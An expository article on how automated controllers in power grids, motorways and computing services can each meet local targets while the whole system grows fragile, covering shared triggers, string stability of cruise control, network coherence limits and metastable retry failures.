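# How local success hides system-wide weakness in infrastructure run by many automated agents

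## What it means for parts to succeed while the whole is fragile

Power grids, motorways and cloud computing services run on many automated controllers, each of which manages one part. A relay protects a single power line, a cruise controller keeps a car at a set distance from the next one, and a program restarts a server that has stopped responding. Dividing the work lets a system grow very large and react quickly, and most of the time it works well. But every controller can meet its own target while the system as a whole moves closer to a blackout, a traffic jam or an outage.

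An *agent* is any automated unit that senses, decides and acts on its own part of a system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, applies the word to everything from a heating controller to a self-driving car. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, focuses on agents built on language models but also counts rule-based automation.

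A *local measure* is a figure that one agent, or one agent and its neighbours, can observe, such as the gap to the car ahead or a site's uptime. A *system measure* is a figure that exists only for the whole system, such as the number of cars a motorway carries in an hour or the most power that a single disturbance could remove from a grid. Any device can read grid frequency from a wall socket, but it counts as a system measure because it reflects the balance of supply and demand across the entire grid. It describes only the present balance and does not show how many other devices would switch off at the next disturbance.

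*Masking* occurs when local measures stay good while a system measure worsens or the risk of a system failure grows. A worsening system measure is easier to catch, since anyone who counts cars over the whole road will notice that throughput is falling. If only the risk has grown, every local and system measure may look normal until the failure, so someone has to calculate or test how the system would respond to a disturbance that has not yet happened.

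Masking differs from ordinary component failure because every part is working as its designers specified, so there is no faulty part to find. When a transformer overheats, by contrast, the local measure catches the fault: its temperature reading becomes abnormal, an alarm sounds, and a crew repairs or replaces it. A useful test is to imagine replacing each agent with a new one of the same design in perfect working order. This would fix an ordinary failure but leave a masked weakness in place. Both can occur in the same event, since a broken component is often the disturbance that exposes a weakness nobody had measured.

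*Masking* can happen, but local success is not in itself a bad sign. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) says only that the properties of a system "cannot necessarily be inferred" from those of its agents. Many systems are sturdier than their parts, for example because they have spares that take over when a part fails.

### A hundred sites and one voltage dip

Suppose a hundred sites, such as data centres, each draw 20 megawatts (MW) from the same grid. Occasionally, a short circuit somewhere on the network lowers the voltage at all hundred sites for a fraction of a second. Engineers call staying connected through such a dip *ride-through*. Each site rides through 99% of dips and disconnects on the other 1%.

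If the sites act independently, the number that leave during a given dip follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and a probability of 0.01. One site leaves on average, which removes 20 MW. The chance that ten or more leave together is about 7.6 in 100 million, so a grid operator can reasonably ignore it.

Now suppose the sites share one trigger, such as the same protective setting from the same supplier, so that a dip disconnects either all of them or none. Each site still disconnects on 1% of dips, but the grid now loses 2,000 MW at once when that happens, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

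| | Sites act independently | Sites share one trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Dips on which a given site leaves | 1% | 1% |
| Average loss per dip | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| Dips on which no site leaves | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more leave together | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Largest loss to expect in 1,000 dips | 100 to 120 MW | 2,000 MW |

Each site's manager sees only the top row, which is identical in the two systems. However carefully a site keeps its records, they can't distinguish the two systems, because they don't show what the other sites did at the same moment. In probability terms, the systems have the same marginal distributions but different joint distributions.

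The average loss is also identical, even though it covers the whole system. Detecting the fragility therefore requires a system-level measure that depends on whether sites leave together, such as the largest loss from one disturbance.

The table's third row is perhaps the most awkward for an operator, because it shows that the fragile system looks better most of the time. When the sites are independent, losses are small but frequent, with at least one site disconnecting on nearly two dips in three. When the sites share a trigger, none disconnects on 99 dips out of 100, and there is about a 60% chance that none disconnects during the first fifty dips. An operator who judged the two systems by their first fifty dips would probably prefer the fragile one.

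Comparing accurately timed logs from two sites does distinguish the two systems. When one site disconnects, a given other site also disconnects 1% of the time in the independent system and every time in the other. A single disconnection is therefore nearly enough to tell which system it is, provided someone has both logs. Before the first disconnection, the logs don't help, and an investigator would have to examine the settings.

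Real sites would rarely share everything, but the danger remains even when they share much less. Suppose a common trigger disconnects all hundred sites on one dip in a thousand, and each site otherwise disconnects on its own on 0.9% of dips. Each site's record still shows a rate of about 1%, but the chance of losing ten or more together is about one in a thousand, some thirteen thousand times the figure for independent sites. The example is idealised, but groups of data centres have dropped off American grids together during voltage disturbances.

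The example also affects how to define the problem. Darius and colleagues follow the usual view that emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole that nobody can deduce from the individual components, arises from the components' interaction. The hundred sites never exchange a signal, but reacting to the same event in the same way is enough to make the whole fragile. Anyone who looked for masking only in how agents communicate would miss this case.

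### Four routes to masking

At least four mechanisms can produce masking. First, a disturbance can grow along a chain. If each car in a line brakes 5% harder than the one ahead, no driver notices, but over forty cars the braking becomes seven times as strong. Second, a large formation or network can drift slowly out of shape while every gap between neighbours stays nearly correct, because small errors in the same direction add up across many gaps. Third, many agents can take the same action at once because they share a trigger, a setting or a model, which is the *common response* of the hundred sites. Fourth, protective reactions can set one another off, as when a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to the lines beside it, and their relays disconnect them too.

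Writers on groups of AI agents often describe the symptoms without separating these mechanisms. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) warns that growing populations of agents may show oscillations, runaway feedback and systemic fragility, which would be especially dangerous in infrastructure. It also suggests, as a conjecture, that the complexity of their dynamics may increase exponentially with their number. Among the hundred sites, the worst loss under a shared trigger grows only in proportion to the number of sites, though that is still serious. The remedy also depends on the mechanism. Giving each site a different voltage setting would keep the sites from all responding together, but varying the settings would not by itself help a line of cars in which every car overreacts to the one ahead.

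### Which agents act in infrastructure in 2026

The relevant agents are fixed-rule controllers, controllers trained on data, and agents built on language models. The evidence of their use is very uneven. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) lists smart-grid scheduling, adaptive traffic control and algorithmic trading among the real-world deployments of multi-agent systems, but it draws the list from research literature. Grid operators' own documents are a better guide to what is running, and they mostly describe more modest systems.

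Fixed-rule controllers are the oldest kind and do most of the automatic work. They include the governors that adjust a generator's output as frequency changes, the relays that disconnect faulty lines, and ordinary cruise control. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, balances some 1,250 generating units in real time. A fixed-rule dispatch program sets the units' output every few minutes, and the same calculation produces market prices. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that most pricing anomalies came from erroneous input data. ERCOT was checking for anomalies with a rule-based model, and some problems could stay undetected for more than six months. The case concerns prices rather than physical stability, but it shows how a program can repeatedly calculate correctly and still produce wrong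 results because its inputs are wrong.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, uses machine-learning models every day, mostly to forecast. It describes two forecasting tools, one for the charge held in the state's batteries and one for the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, update every hour, and average the results of several models. Staff use the forecasts to identify and analyse problems in the market. ERCOT lists real-time control of frequency and voltage by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, only as a possible use for the industry. It says its adoption of AI has been slow, partly because engineers find it hard to see how a model reached its answer.

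Work has advanced since that account, which dates from August 2025. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that by December 2026 ERCOT was working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is paying for tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Neither effort is evidence that a learned controller already runs a large grid unsupervised. Driverless taxis, by contrast, steer and brake without human approval.

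A forecast can matter for masking even though it does not act and so is not an agent. If a thousand batteries charge and discharge according to the same forecast, it becomes a shared trigger, because an error in it affects all of them at once.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of automated agent in infrastructure. Reid and colleagues define such an agent as a model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through the tools available to it and observes the outcome. The best-documented case in a grid control centre comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing them takes analysts around 40 hours. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO now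 uses a system of several agents. One agent writes nightly reports on the requests, another answers questions about operating procedures, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Others combine these functions. Together they analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work, and the reviewers make the final decisions.

Khuhro is a senior vice-president of OATI, which built the system with CAISO, so the article's praise needs discounting. The basic facts have some support elsewhere. *CEO report* (Mainzer, 2025), a memo from CAISO's chief executive to its governing bodies, confirms an AI pilot programme in operations. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes grid operators testing each of four agents individually that July, because AI systems can hallucinate, with validation to follow. This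 is a sensible way to begin, and it measures each agent's performance separately. In the live system, the agents share context through a common orchestrator, the program that coordinates them, so a mistake there could reach several agents at once. There is no public record of whether anyone has tested for that.

Other language-model tools are further removed from the controls. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers a tool for open testing that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi presents a US national laboratory's alarm dashboard and describes AI's role as assisting the operator and automating repetitive tasks. In all these cases, the model's output can affect the controls only through a person.

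It is unclear how long that person will remain an effective check. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in. The operators' documents do not support so strong a claim about the present, at least for electricity, where most of the documented uses are forecasts and advice, but the direction is plausible. A reviewer who receives 500 finished analyses each morning has the authority to reject any of them, but is unlikely to repeat 40 hours of work to find the one that is wrong.

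Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, and that the operators of those services increasingly need AI. A utility can meet its reliability target and a data centre its uptime target even if neither operator has considered what happens when a power cut disables the software that helps to restore power, because local measures don't cover this mutual dependence.

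Regulators are only beginning to find out which AI systems utilities use. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes one expert's view that few utilities could trace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for those actions after the event. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission moved to require utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI and which kind of model they employ, with the first filings due within 60 days, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Each filing will describe one company, so the commission could find out whether several companies depend on the same model only by comparing the filings, and only if they identify the models precisely enough.

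## Mathematical results on chains of locally controlled vehicles and nodes

Control theorists have proved exact results about two of the routes to masking, growth along a chain and slow drift out of shape, mainly by studying lines of cars. Some of the proofs cover every controller of a given type, including ones that nobody has built. This generality depends on simplified models, in which the vehicles are usually identical, the road is flat and most of the equations are linear.

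### A line of cars in which every car is stable

Most adaptive cruise control keeps a constant time gap, which means that the target distance to the car ahead grows with speed. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe such a system with one equation:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

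Here η is the gap at a standstill and T is the desired time gap in seconds. The gain k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects an error in its gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. This version has no delay.

If the car ahead holds a steady speed, an error in the follower's gap behaves like a weight on a damped spring, with stiffness k₁ and damping k₁T + k₂. Both are positive whenever the gains k₁ and k₂ and the time gap T are positive, so the error dies away. This property is called local stability, and a test with one follower behind a steady leader would confirm it.

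In a longer line, the car ahead is itself correcting an error, so its speed varies. Let that speed swing up and down at a frequency of ω radians per second. The follower's speed swings at the same frequency, and the ratio of its swing to the swing of the car ahead is

√[ (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²) ]

*String stability* is the property that a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each vehicle in a line to the next. It requires that this ratio never exceed 1, so the numerator must never exceed the denominator. Subtracting the numerator from the denominator leaves

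ω² × (ω² + k₁²T² + 2k₁k₂T − 2k₁)

The hardest case is a very slow swing, for which the ω² inside the bracket vanishes. Dividing the rest by k₁ gives the condition

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

In *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) state a general form of this condition for any car-following rule, and it reduces to the same inequality here. Any positive gains make each car stable, but only some make the line stable. Gunter and colleagues illustrate the difference by simulating nine followers with both gains at 0.5. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the left side of the condition is 1.03 and the cars overshoot when the leader brakes. With a gap of 3.2 seconds, the left side is 8.32 and each car responds more smoothly than the one ahead.

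With k₁ = k₂ = 0.2 and T = 1.5 seconds, the left side is only 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05, about half of what the line needs to be stable, even without a sensor delay. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) uses these values, with a sensor delay of 0.1 seconds, as an example of an unstable model, and its road tests found the same instability in commercial cars.

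Each of these cars performs well behind a steady leader, and the amplitude of an error shrinks by nearly two-thirds every four seconds. In a line, however, any swing with a period longer than about 14 seconds grows from car to car. Growth is greatest at about 0.30 radians per second, or one cycle every 21 seconds, where each car's swing is about 1.12 times that of the car ahead. At that frequency, the swing is 2.2 times its original size after seven cars and 10 times after twenty.

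At 30 metres per second, with a standstill gap of 10 metres, the target gap is 55 metres. If the lead car's speed oscillates by 1 metre per second at the worst frequency, the first follower's gap oscillates by 2.3 metres, which few people would call a fault. The twentieth follower's gap oscillates by about 21 metres and its speed by 10 metres per second.

Local success therefore only partly hides the weakness here. Local measures look good at the front of the line and in any test with two cars, but the gap at the back varies widely. If the leader holds a steady speed, the line eventually settles because every car in it is locally stable. However, the peak of the disturbance before it settles grows with the length of the line.

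One remedy is a longer time gap. With the same gains, the condition holds for gaps of about 2.3 seconds or more, just outside the range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds that Korbmacher and colleagues give for the international standard on cruise control, ISO 15622. A longer gap would also reduce road capacity. With cars 5 metres long at the speed above, a lane carries 1,800 cars an hour at a gap of 1.5 seconds and about 1,280 at 2.3. The designer of a single car has little reason to choose the longer gap, since the car is locally stable either way and the benefit goes to the traffic behind it.

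Another remedy is a stronger response to speed differences. Raising k₂ from 0.2 to 0.52 would satisfy the condition at 1.5 seconds, and it has no drawback in these equations. But stronger gains can achieve only so much in real cars, because engines and brakes respond late. *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) derives a minimum time gap for cars with such a lag. Suitable gains keep the line string stable above that gap for every lag up to a chosen maximum.

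### Why the distance to the car ahead is not enough

If T is zero, the cars keep the same distance at every speed, which would fit the most cars on a road. The condition then becomes 0 ≥ 2, which no gains can satisfy.

In *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004) proved that this failure extends to every linear controller that tries to hold a constant distance using only the gap ahead. The key quantity is again a ratio, this time of one car's gap error to that of the car ahead. The ratio equals 1 for extremely slow errors, because a car must eventually travel as far as the car it follows, and falls to zero for very fast errors.

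A theorem from control theory connects the two extremes. It states that the logarithm of the ratio, divided by ω² and integrated over all frequencies, cannot be negative. The logarithm is negative wherever errors shrink, so if errors shrink at some frequencies they must grow at others, though a designer can choose where.

In one worked example, the ratio peaks at 1.21, so errors at the worst frequency grow by 21% from each car to the next. When the lead car broadcasts its position to all the others, and each controller splits its effort equally between following the car ahead and following the leader, the peak falls to 0.605 and errors at every frequency shrink along the line.

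Following the leader alone would stop errors from spreading, but each car would then ignore disturbances to the car directly in front of it. Splitting each car's response equally between the two is a compromise between avoiding a collision with the car in front and protecting the rest of the line. Seiler and colleagues proved that if each car instead responds equally to the cars ahead and behind, which needs no radio, the effect of disturbances still grows without limit as the line gets longer.

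In *Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability*, Farnam and Sarlette (2018) proved that even sophisticated controllers cannot keep gap errors within a limit that holds for lines of every length. The controllers could be nonlinear, change over time, keep a memory, exchange messages with nearby vehicles and take account of the length of the line. The proof assumes that all vehicles follow the same rule, measure position and speed only relative to their neighbours, and update at fixed intervals.

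The proof constructs a disturbance that such controllers handle badly. The push on each vehicle increases steadily from one end of the line to the other, so neighbours receive almost the same push. The vehicles in the middle all measure the same errors in their gaps and follow the same rule, so they speed up or slow down together and the gaps stay wrong. Useful information can come only from the two ends, and it travels just a few vehicles per update.

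Suppose 1,000 vehicles update ten times a second, react to one vehicle on each side and receive a push of at most 0.1 metres per second squared. After 25 seconds, every gap in the middle half of the line is wrong by about 3 centimetres. No driver would notice that, so the theorem mainly concerns extremely long lines and does not predict collisions in ordinary ones. But the 500 errors all have the same sign, so together they put the middle of the line out by 16 metres.

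String stability does not prevent this kind of drift. According to *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (2018), a well-chosen controller with a time gap keeps the ratio below 1 at every frequency except zero, where it is exactly 1. Very slow changes therefore pass down even a string-stable line with almost no reduction.

### Formations that drift while neighbours stay close

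*Coherence* is how closely a large formation or network moves as one body over its whole length, rather than between neighbours. Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011) studied it in *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* under ordinary conditions, with small random disturbances constantly acting on every member.

Their simplest model is consensus, in which each node in a network adjusts a number towards the numbers of its neighbours. The number might be the amount of data on one server in a storage system that balances its load. If M nodes form a ring, the number x at node k changes at the rate

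β(x at node k−1 − x at node k) + β(x at node k+1 − x at node k) + random noise

where β is the strength of the correction. Without noise, all the nodes would converge on the same number. With noise, they keep fluctuating around their average, and the question is how far they stray.

Bamieh and colleagues measure local and macroscopic error with long-run variances. On a ring of M nodes, the local error is half the variance of the difference between two neighbours. The macroscopic measures are the variance of a node's deviation from the average of all nodes and the variance of the difference between nodes on opposite sides of the ring. If β = 1 and the noise has unit strength, the local error is (1 − 1/M)/4, the variance of the deviation from the average is (M² − 1)/(24M), or about M/24, and the variance of the difference across the ring is M/8.

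| Nodes on the ring | Local error | Deviation from average | Difference across the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.41 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.248 | 4.2 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 42 | 125 |

Between 100 and 1,000 nodes, the local error barely changes while both system measures grow tenfold. This is an almost pure case of masking because, unlike in the line of cars, no node on the ring has a bad local reading.

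Any pattern on the ring is a sum of waves. The longest wave rises and falls once around the ring, the next longest twice, and so on. The noise feeds all the waves equally, but the correction depends on differences between neighbours, which are small in a long wave. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, the longest wave takes about 100,000 times as long to die away as the shortest, so it grows much larger.

The local error gives almost no weight to these long waves. It multiplies each wave's variance by a factor that depends on how much neighbours differ in that wave. This factor exactly cancels the build-up, so every wave contributes the same amount to the local error. On the ring of 1,000 nodes, the longest wave accounts for 61% of the deviation from the average but only 0.2% of the local error. The ten longest waves account for 94% of the deviation and 2% of the local error. Averaging more local readings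 would not help, because the long waves would still contribute almost nothing to the result.

The differences between neighbours are small and almost independent, so they accumulate like the steps of a random walk. On the ring of 1,000 nodes, neighbours typically differ by about 0.7 and nodes on opposite sides by about 11.

The result depends strongly on the network's dimension. A line of cars has one dimension, a flat mesh has two, and a lattice that also has neighbours above and below has three. The next table shows how the variances grow with the number of members, M, leaving out constant factors. "Relative" variances are measured against neighbours, and "absolute" ones against a fixed reference, such as the road or the planned trajectory.

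| Type of network and feedback | Local error in 1, 2 and 3 dimensions | Deviation from average: 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | bounded | M | log M | bounded |
| Vehicles, absolute position and speed | bounded | bounded | bounded | bounded |
| Vehicles, one absolute and one relative | bounded | M | log M | bounded |
| Vehicles, relative position and speed | M, log M, bounded | M³ | M | M^(1/3) |

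More dimensions help because long waves make up a smaller share of all possible waves. Vehicles do worse than consensus nodes when all their information is relative, because they have momentum and the controller must correct speed as well as position. In that case the local error also grows with the number of vehicles, so the system-wide error is only partly hidden. Putting ten times as many vehicles in a line multiplies the local variance by ten and the variance of the deviation from the average by a thousand.

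Bamieh and colleagues also proved a lower bound to test whether better controllers could avoid these growth rates. They showed that no linear feedback rule improves on the rates in the table, whatever its gains, if it has no memory, is the same for all members, responds only to members within a fixed distance and uses limited control effort. They measure effort by the variance of the control signal. They also assume that the vehicles respond symmetrically to both sides, mainly to simplify the calculation.

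A node that responds only to nearby nodes receives very little information about a wave that spans the network. If the network doubles in length, the feedback corrects its longest wave only about a quarter as strongly. Stronger gains would compensate, but the limit on control effort also limits the gains. In a one-dimensional consensus network, increasing the gain β in proportion to the network's size M would keep the deviation bounded, but the paper describes ever-growing gains as unacceptable in any realistic system.

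They also simulated a line of 100 vehicles that used only relative position and speed. The line as a whole slowly stretched and contracted, even though the gaps between neighboring vehicles were well regulated. When only the lead vehicle was disturbed, the disturbances didn't grow along the line, so the same formation was string stable but incoherent. The authors stress that string instability and incoherence are distinct weaknesses, which means a platoon that passed a string-stability test could still drift badly.

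Bamieh and colleagues treat poor coherence as a problem of throughput, not safety, because the gaps between vehicles stay under control. This is convincing where the local error is bounded. The argument is weaker for the feedback they simulated, because the local error then also grows with the length of the line, and a long enough line would have dangerous gaps. Road vehicles avoid this problem because air drag and a speedometer both provide absolute information about speed.

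### What wider information changes

Absolute information also explains why a time gap makes string stability possible. In the cruise-control equation, T multiplies the car's own speed, which the car measures against the road. Coherence requires absolute position as well, because a line of vehicles that measure absolute speed but only relative position still deviates from its average in proportion to M. The deviation stays bounded when both measurements are absolute.

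Memory can partly substitute for the missing position. In *On Fundamental Limitations of Dynamic Feedback Control in Regular Large-Scale Networks*, Tegling, Mitra and colleagues (2017) gave each controller one stored value to update and share with its neighbours. But when all the measurements were relative, this memory didn't improve the rate at which deviation grew with network size. In simulations of 20 to 200 vehicles, the deviation grew roughly with the cube of the number of vehicles, with or without memory. At 200 vehicles the variance was lower with memory, so a test at that size alone could have suggested that memory solved the problem.

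When the controllers also had perfect measurements of absolute speed, memory could in theory make even a line fully coherent. A controller can estimate its position by adding up its speed over time, but errors in the speed measurement add up too. Tegling and colleagues note that the stored values can drift apart and destabilise the system unless neighbours keep averaging them, and that the benefit is very sensitive to how they do so. They conjecture that no finite amount of memory would overcome the limit for relative measurements, but the question remains open.

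Each car can also receive data from several cars ahead. *Generalized String-Stability Criteria for Consensus Protocols* (2026) analyses long lines in which each follower has data from a fixed number of its immediate predecessors. In this model, that number determines how disturbances pass along the line, and it doesn't matter which predecessor a disturbance comes from. Controllers that also use higher derivatives, such as acceleration, may oscillate with poor damping if they have data from too few predecessors.

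Broadcasting the leader's position gives every vehicle the same reference, but if the broadcast were wrong, every vehicle would respond to the same error. The theorems above leave out this risk because they assume perfect measurements and messages. A designer would have to weigh it against the benefits of wider information that the theorems establish.

### From vehicles to power grids

Similar equations describe generators on a grid. A generator's rotor angle corresponds to a vehicle's position, and its frequency corresponds to the vehicle's speed. *Coherence in Synchronizing Power Networks with Distributed Integral Control* (Andreasson, Tegling and colleagues, 2017) compares three kinds of control. It models random step changes in demand and calculates how far the generators' frequencies depart from their common average while the grid settles.

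Under droop control, the standard method, each generator adjusts its output in proportion to its own frequency error. The departure per generator is then proportional to a sum that depends on how well connected the grid is. On some sparse networks, such as trees and flat meshes, this departure grows without limit as the number of generators increases.

A central controller that tracks the average frequency and sends every generator the same correction gives exactly the same result. It restores the average to the right value but does not correct the differences between generators. Information about the whole system is therefore not enough if the controller uses it only to correct the average.

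In the distributed method that worked, each generator adds up its own frequency error over time and continually averages this total with its neighbours' totals. The departure per generator then stays bounded on any network, however large. As with the vehicles, the controllers combine memory with an absolute reference, here the nominal frequency of 50 or 60 hertz.

In a simulation of the Nordic grid with 469 generators, the distributed method performed much better than droop control when the averaging between neighbours was weak. The advantage almost disappeared when the averaging was strong, because very fast averaging makes the method behave like the central controller. Removing the averaging often gives the best theoretical score, but constant measurement noise can then destabilise the grid.

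Andreasson and colleagues assumed that all generators have the same inertia and damping, and studied small disturbances. They caution that their results may not apply to extreme events, so we can learn little about blackouts from their work. It does show that the choice of system measure matters. Earlier studies of similar models had measured the energy lost while the generators settled, and that loss always stayed bounded per generator. An operator who tracked only energy losses would miss the growing differences in frequency.

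The same problem arises in consensus networks. Bamieh and colleagues point out that the slowest wave takes longer to die away as a network grows, in any number of dimensions. Even a three-dimensional network seems to deteriorate without limit when judged by settling time, although its deviation from the average stays bounded.

### Networks that lose stability as they grow

A line of stable cars can amplify disturbances, and a consensus ring can drift, but both return to rest once the disturbances stop. Some networks lose this ability as they grow. In *Scale Fragilities in Localized Consensus Dynamics*, Tegling, Bamieh and Sandberg (2022) studied agents that respond to their neighbours' position, speed and acceleration, or to still higher derivatives. They proved that with local connections, relative measurements and fixed gains, every such network becomes unstable beyond some finite size.

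*Localized high-order consensus destabilizes large-scale networks* (2019) gives an example in which the agents are stable if the network's algebraic connectivity, a measure of how tightly it is connected, exceeds a threshold of 0.5. A network of 34 agents has a connectivity of 0.536 and settles to an equilibrium, so even a test of the complete system would find no problem. Adding one agent with four links lowers the connectivity to 0.493, and the agents' positions then oscillate more and more widely. The original agents still follow the same rules, and 30 of them have the same neighbours as before.

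Agents that respond only to position and speed are less vulnerable, but the theorem still applies to them when influence runs mainly one way, as on a ring where each car follows the one ahead. The cruise-control example above has a similar threshold, even though its cars also measure their own speed. With its gains of 0.2 and time gap of 1.5 seconds, five cars on a ring return to a steady flow after a disturbance, but with six cars the disturbance grows slightly with each trip around the ring.

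It is unclear how often the more severe form occurs in infrastructure, since the theorem requires agents that respond to acceleration or higher derivatives and have no absolute reference. Where the theorem applies, operators can't keep adding units with the same settings. One solution is to give each agent more neighbours as the network grows. On a ring without a leader, the number of neighbours can grow more slowly than the network, so a network a thousand times larger needs about a hundred times as many neighbours per agent. If the agents follow a leader, the number of neighbours must grow in proportion to the network.

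## Mathematical results on overload, interdependence and optimised design

Most of the lines and networks described so far settle down once a disturbance ends, but in other systems the agents' attempts to recover keep the failure going. In mathematical models, a system can also collapse abruptly when two networks depend on each other, when designers have tuned it for the wrong hazard, or when someone adds a power line.

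### A failure that outlasts its cause

A *metastable failure* is a failed state that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for computer services. Brooker (2021) praised the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since such problems are well known in control systems, health care and operations research.

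Suppose a server can answer 300 requests a second and its clients send 280, the rates used in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026). Suppose also that clients resend a request once if they get no answer within one second, and that the server handles every request in order of arrival. On a normal day the queue is short and every answer arrives in time.

Now a network fault stalls the server for ten seconds. During the stall, clients send 2,800 new requests and resend 2,520 of them, so the server comes back to a queue of 5,320, which would take nearly 18 seconds to clear. Each new request joins the back of this queue and times out, so the client sends it again. The server then receives 560 requests a second, 260 more than it can answer, and the queue keeps growing.

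Repairing the network doesn't help, because the long queue now causes timeouts, which lengthen the queue further. The server has no faults, and its throughput is higher than usual at 300 requests a second. But almost all its answers arrive too late to be useful, so its *goodput*, the rate of useful work, has fallen from 280 requests a second to almost zero.

Without resending, the queue of 2,800 requests would shrink by 20 a second and clear in 140 seconds. With resending, each new request counts twice, so the queue shrinks only if clients send fewer than 150 new requests a second. A server with a load below 150 recovers from any stall. Between 150 and 300, it can run well for years but won't recover from a long enough stall. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) call this the vulnerable state in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, and found that retries sustained more than half of the failures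 they studied.

Operators choose the vulnerable state because it is efficient. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second, but a cache that handles 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

### Components that unsettle one another

Researchers had mostly described metastable failures by their symptoms, as overload that sustains itself. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the design flaw that makes these failures possible.

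Each component has a *potential*, a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and positive otherwise. A component's own actions never raise its potential, and if its surroundings behave well enough, the potential falls to zero and stays there. The server's potential is the number of queued requests beyond what it can serve in one time step. The clients' potential is the number of unanswered requests above a normal level. The components must also be compatible, meaning that each can settle once those that affect it have settled. This requirement excludes designs that could never work.

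An action is destabilising if it can raise another component's potential, or fail to lower that potential when it is already above zero. A *metastable fault* is a closed loop of components in which each can take a destabilising action against the next. Clients and the server destabilise each other through actions meant to help them recover. The clients resend requests, and the server spends its time on repeats of requests it has already answered.

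Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that a metastable failure can't happen without such a loop. Without one, at least one component is out of reach of every destabilising action, so it settles. It then becomes part of a well-behaved environment for the rest, and the same argument applies to them until every component has settled.

However, a loop does not always lead to a failure. Queues, timers and operating systems affect the outcome because they determine the order of events. In one simulation, the server could handle 35 requests per step, and clients sent 30 and resent unanswered requests every four steps. The system recovered from a mild surge in demand, but after a more severe one the backlog grew without limit.

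Changing the order in which a server answers requests can therefore remove the failure without removing the loop. If the server in the earlier example answered new requests before repeats, it would start answering them in time again after about two minutes. Clients could also wait longer before each repeat, though this would delay some answers.

To show that a design avoids metastable failure, an engineer first reduces it to a simplified model of queues, timers, resources and messages. The engineer then simulates many random shocks to map how the potentials tend to change from each state. Next, the engineer changes the timing so that destabilising actions are provisional and wait until the stabilising ones have taken effect. Finally, the engineer proves that the system settles from any state that a specified kind of shock could leave it in.

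Farahbakhsh and colleagues applied the method to an incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. When a server stopped sending its regular signal, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After several servers crashed, the others became overloaded and failed to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep too. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so too few servers were running when the replacements started, and they became overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed machines had recovered.

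The new design delays each sleep command by more than the wake-up time plus the time the manager waits for a missing signal, so replacements are running before any overloaded server goes to sleep. The proof holds regardless of why the servers missed their signals, which is useful because engineers rarely know this in advance. It assumes that overload ends the moment enough servers are active and that commands arrive reliably, and it covers a simplified model of the platform.

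More generally, the skeleton may leave out the interaction that matters. The paper describes an earlier incident in which an air-conditioning failure overheated a server and a thermal manager put it to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. An engineer who modelled only requests and queues would have missed this loop, because it depended on the room's temperature.

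### How long a retry storm lasts

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, asked the more quantitative question of which settings allow a retry storm to persist, and for how long. Their model is a Markov chain, which jumps at random between states at rates that depend only on the present state. Each state consists of the number of requests in the server's queue and the number waiting to be resent.

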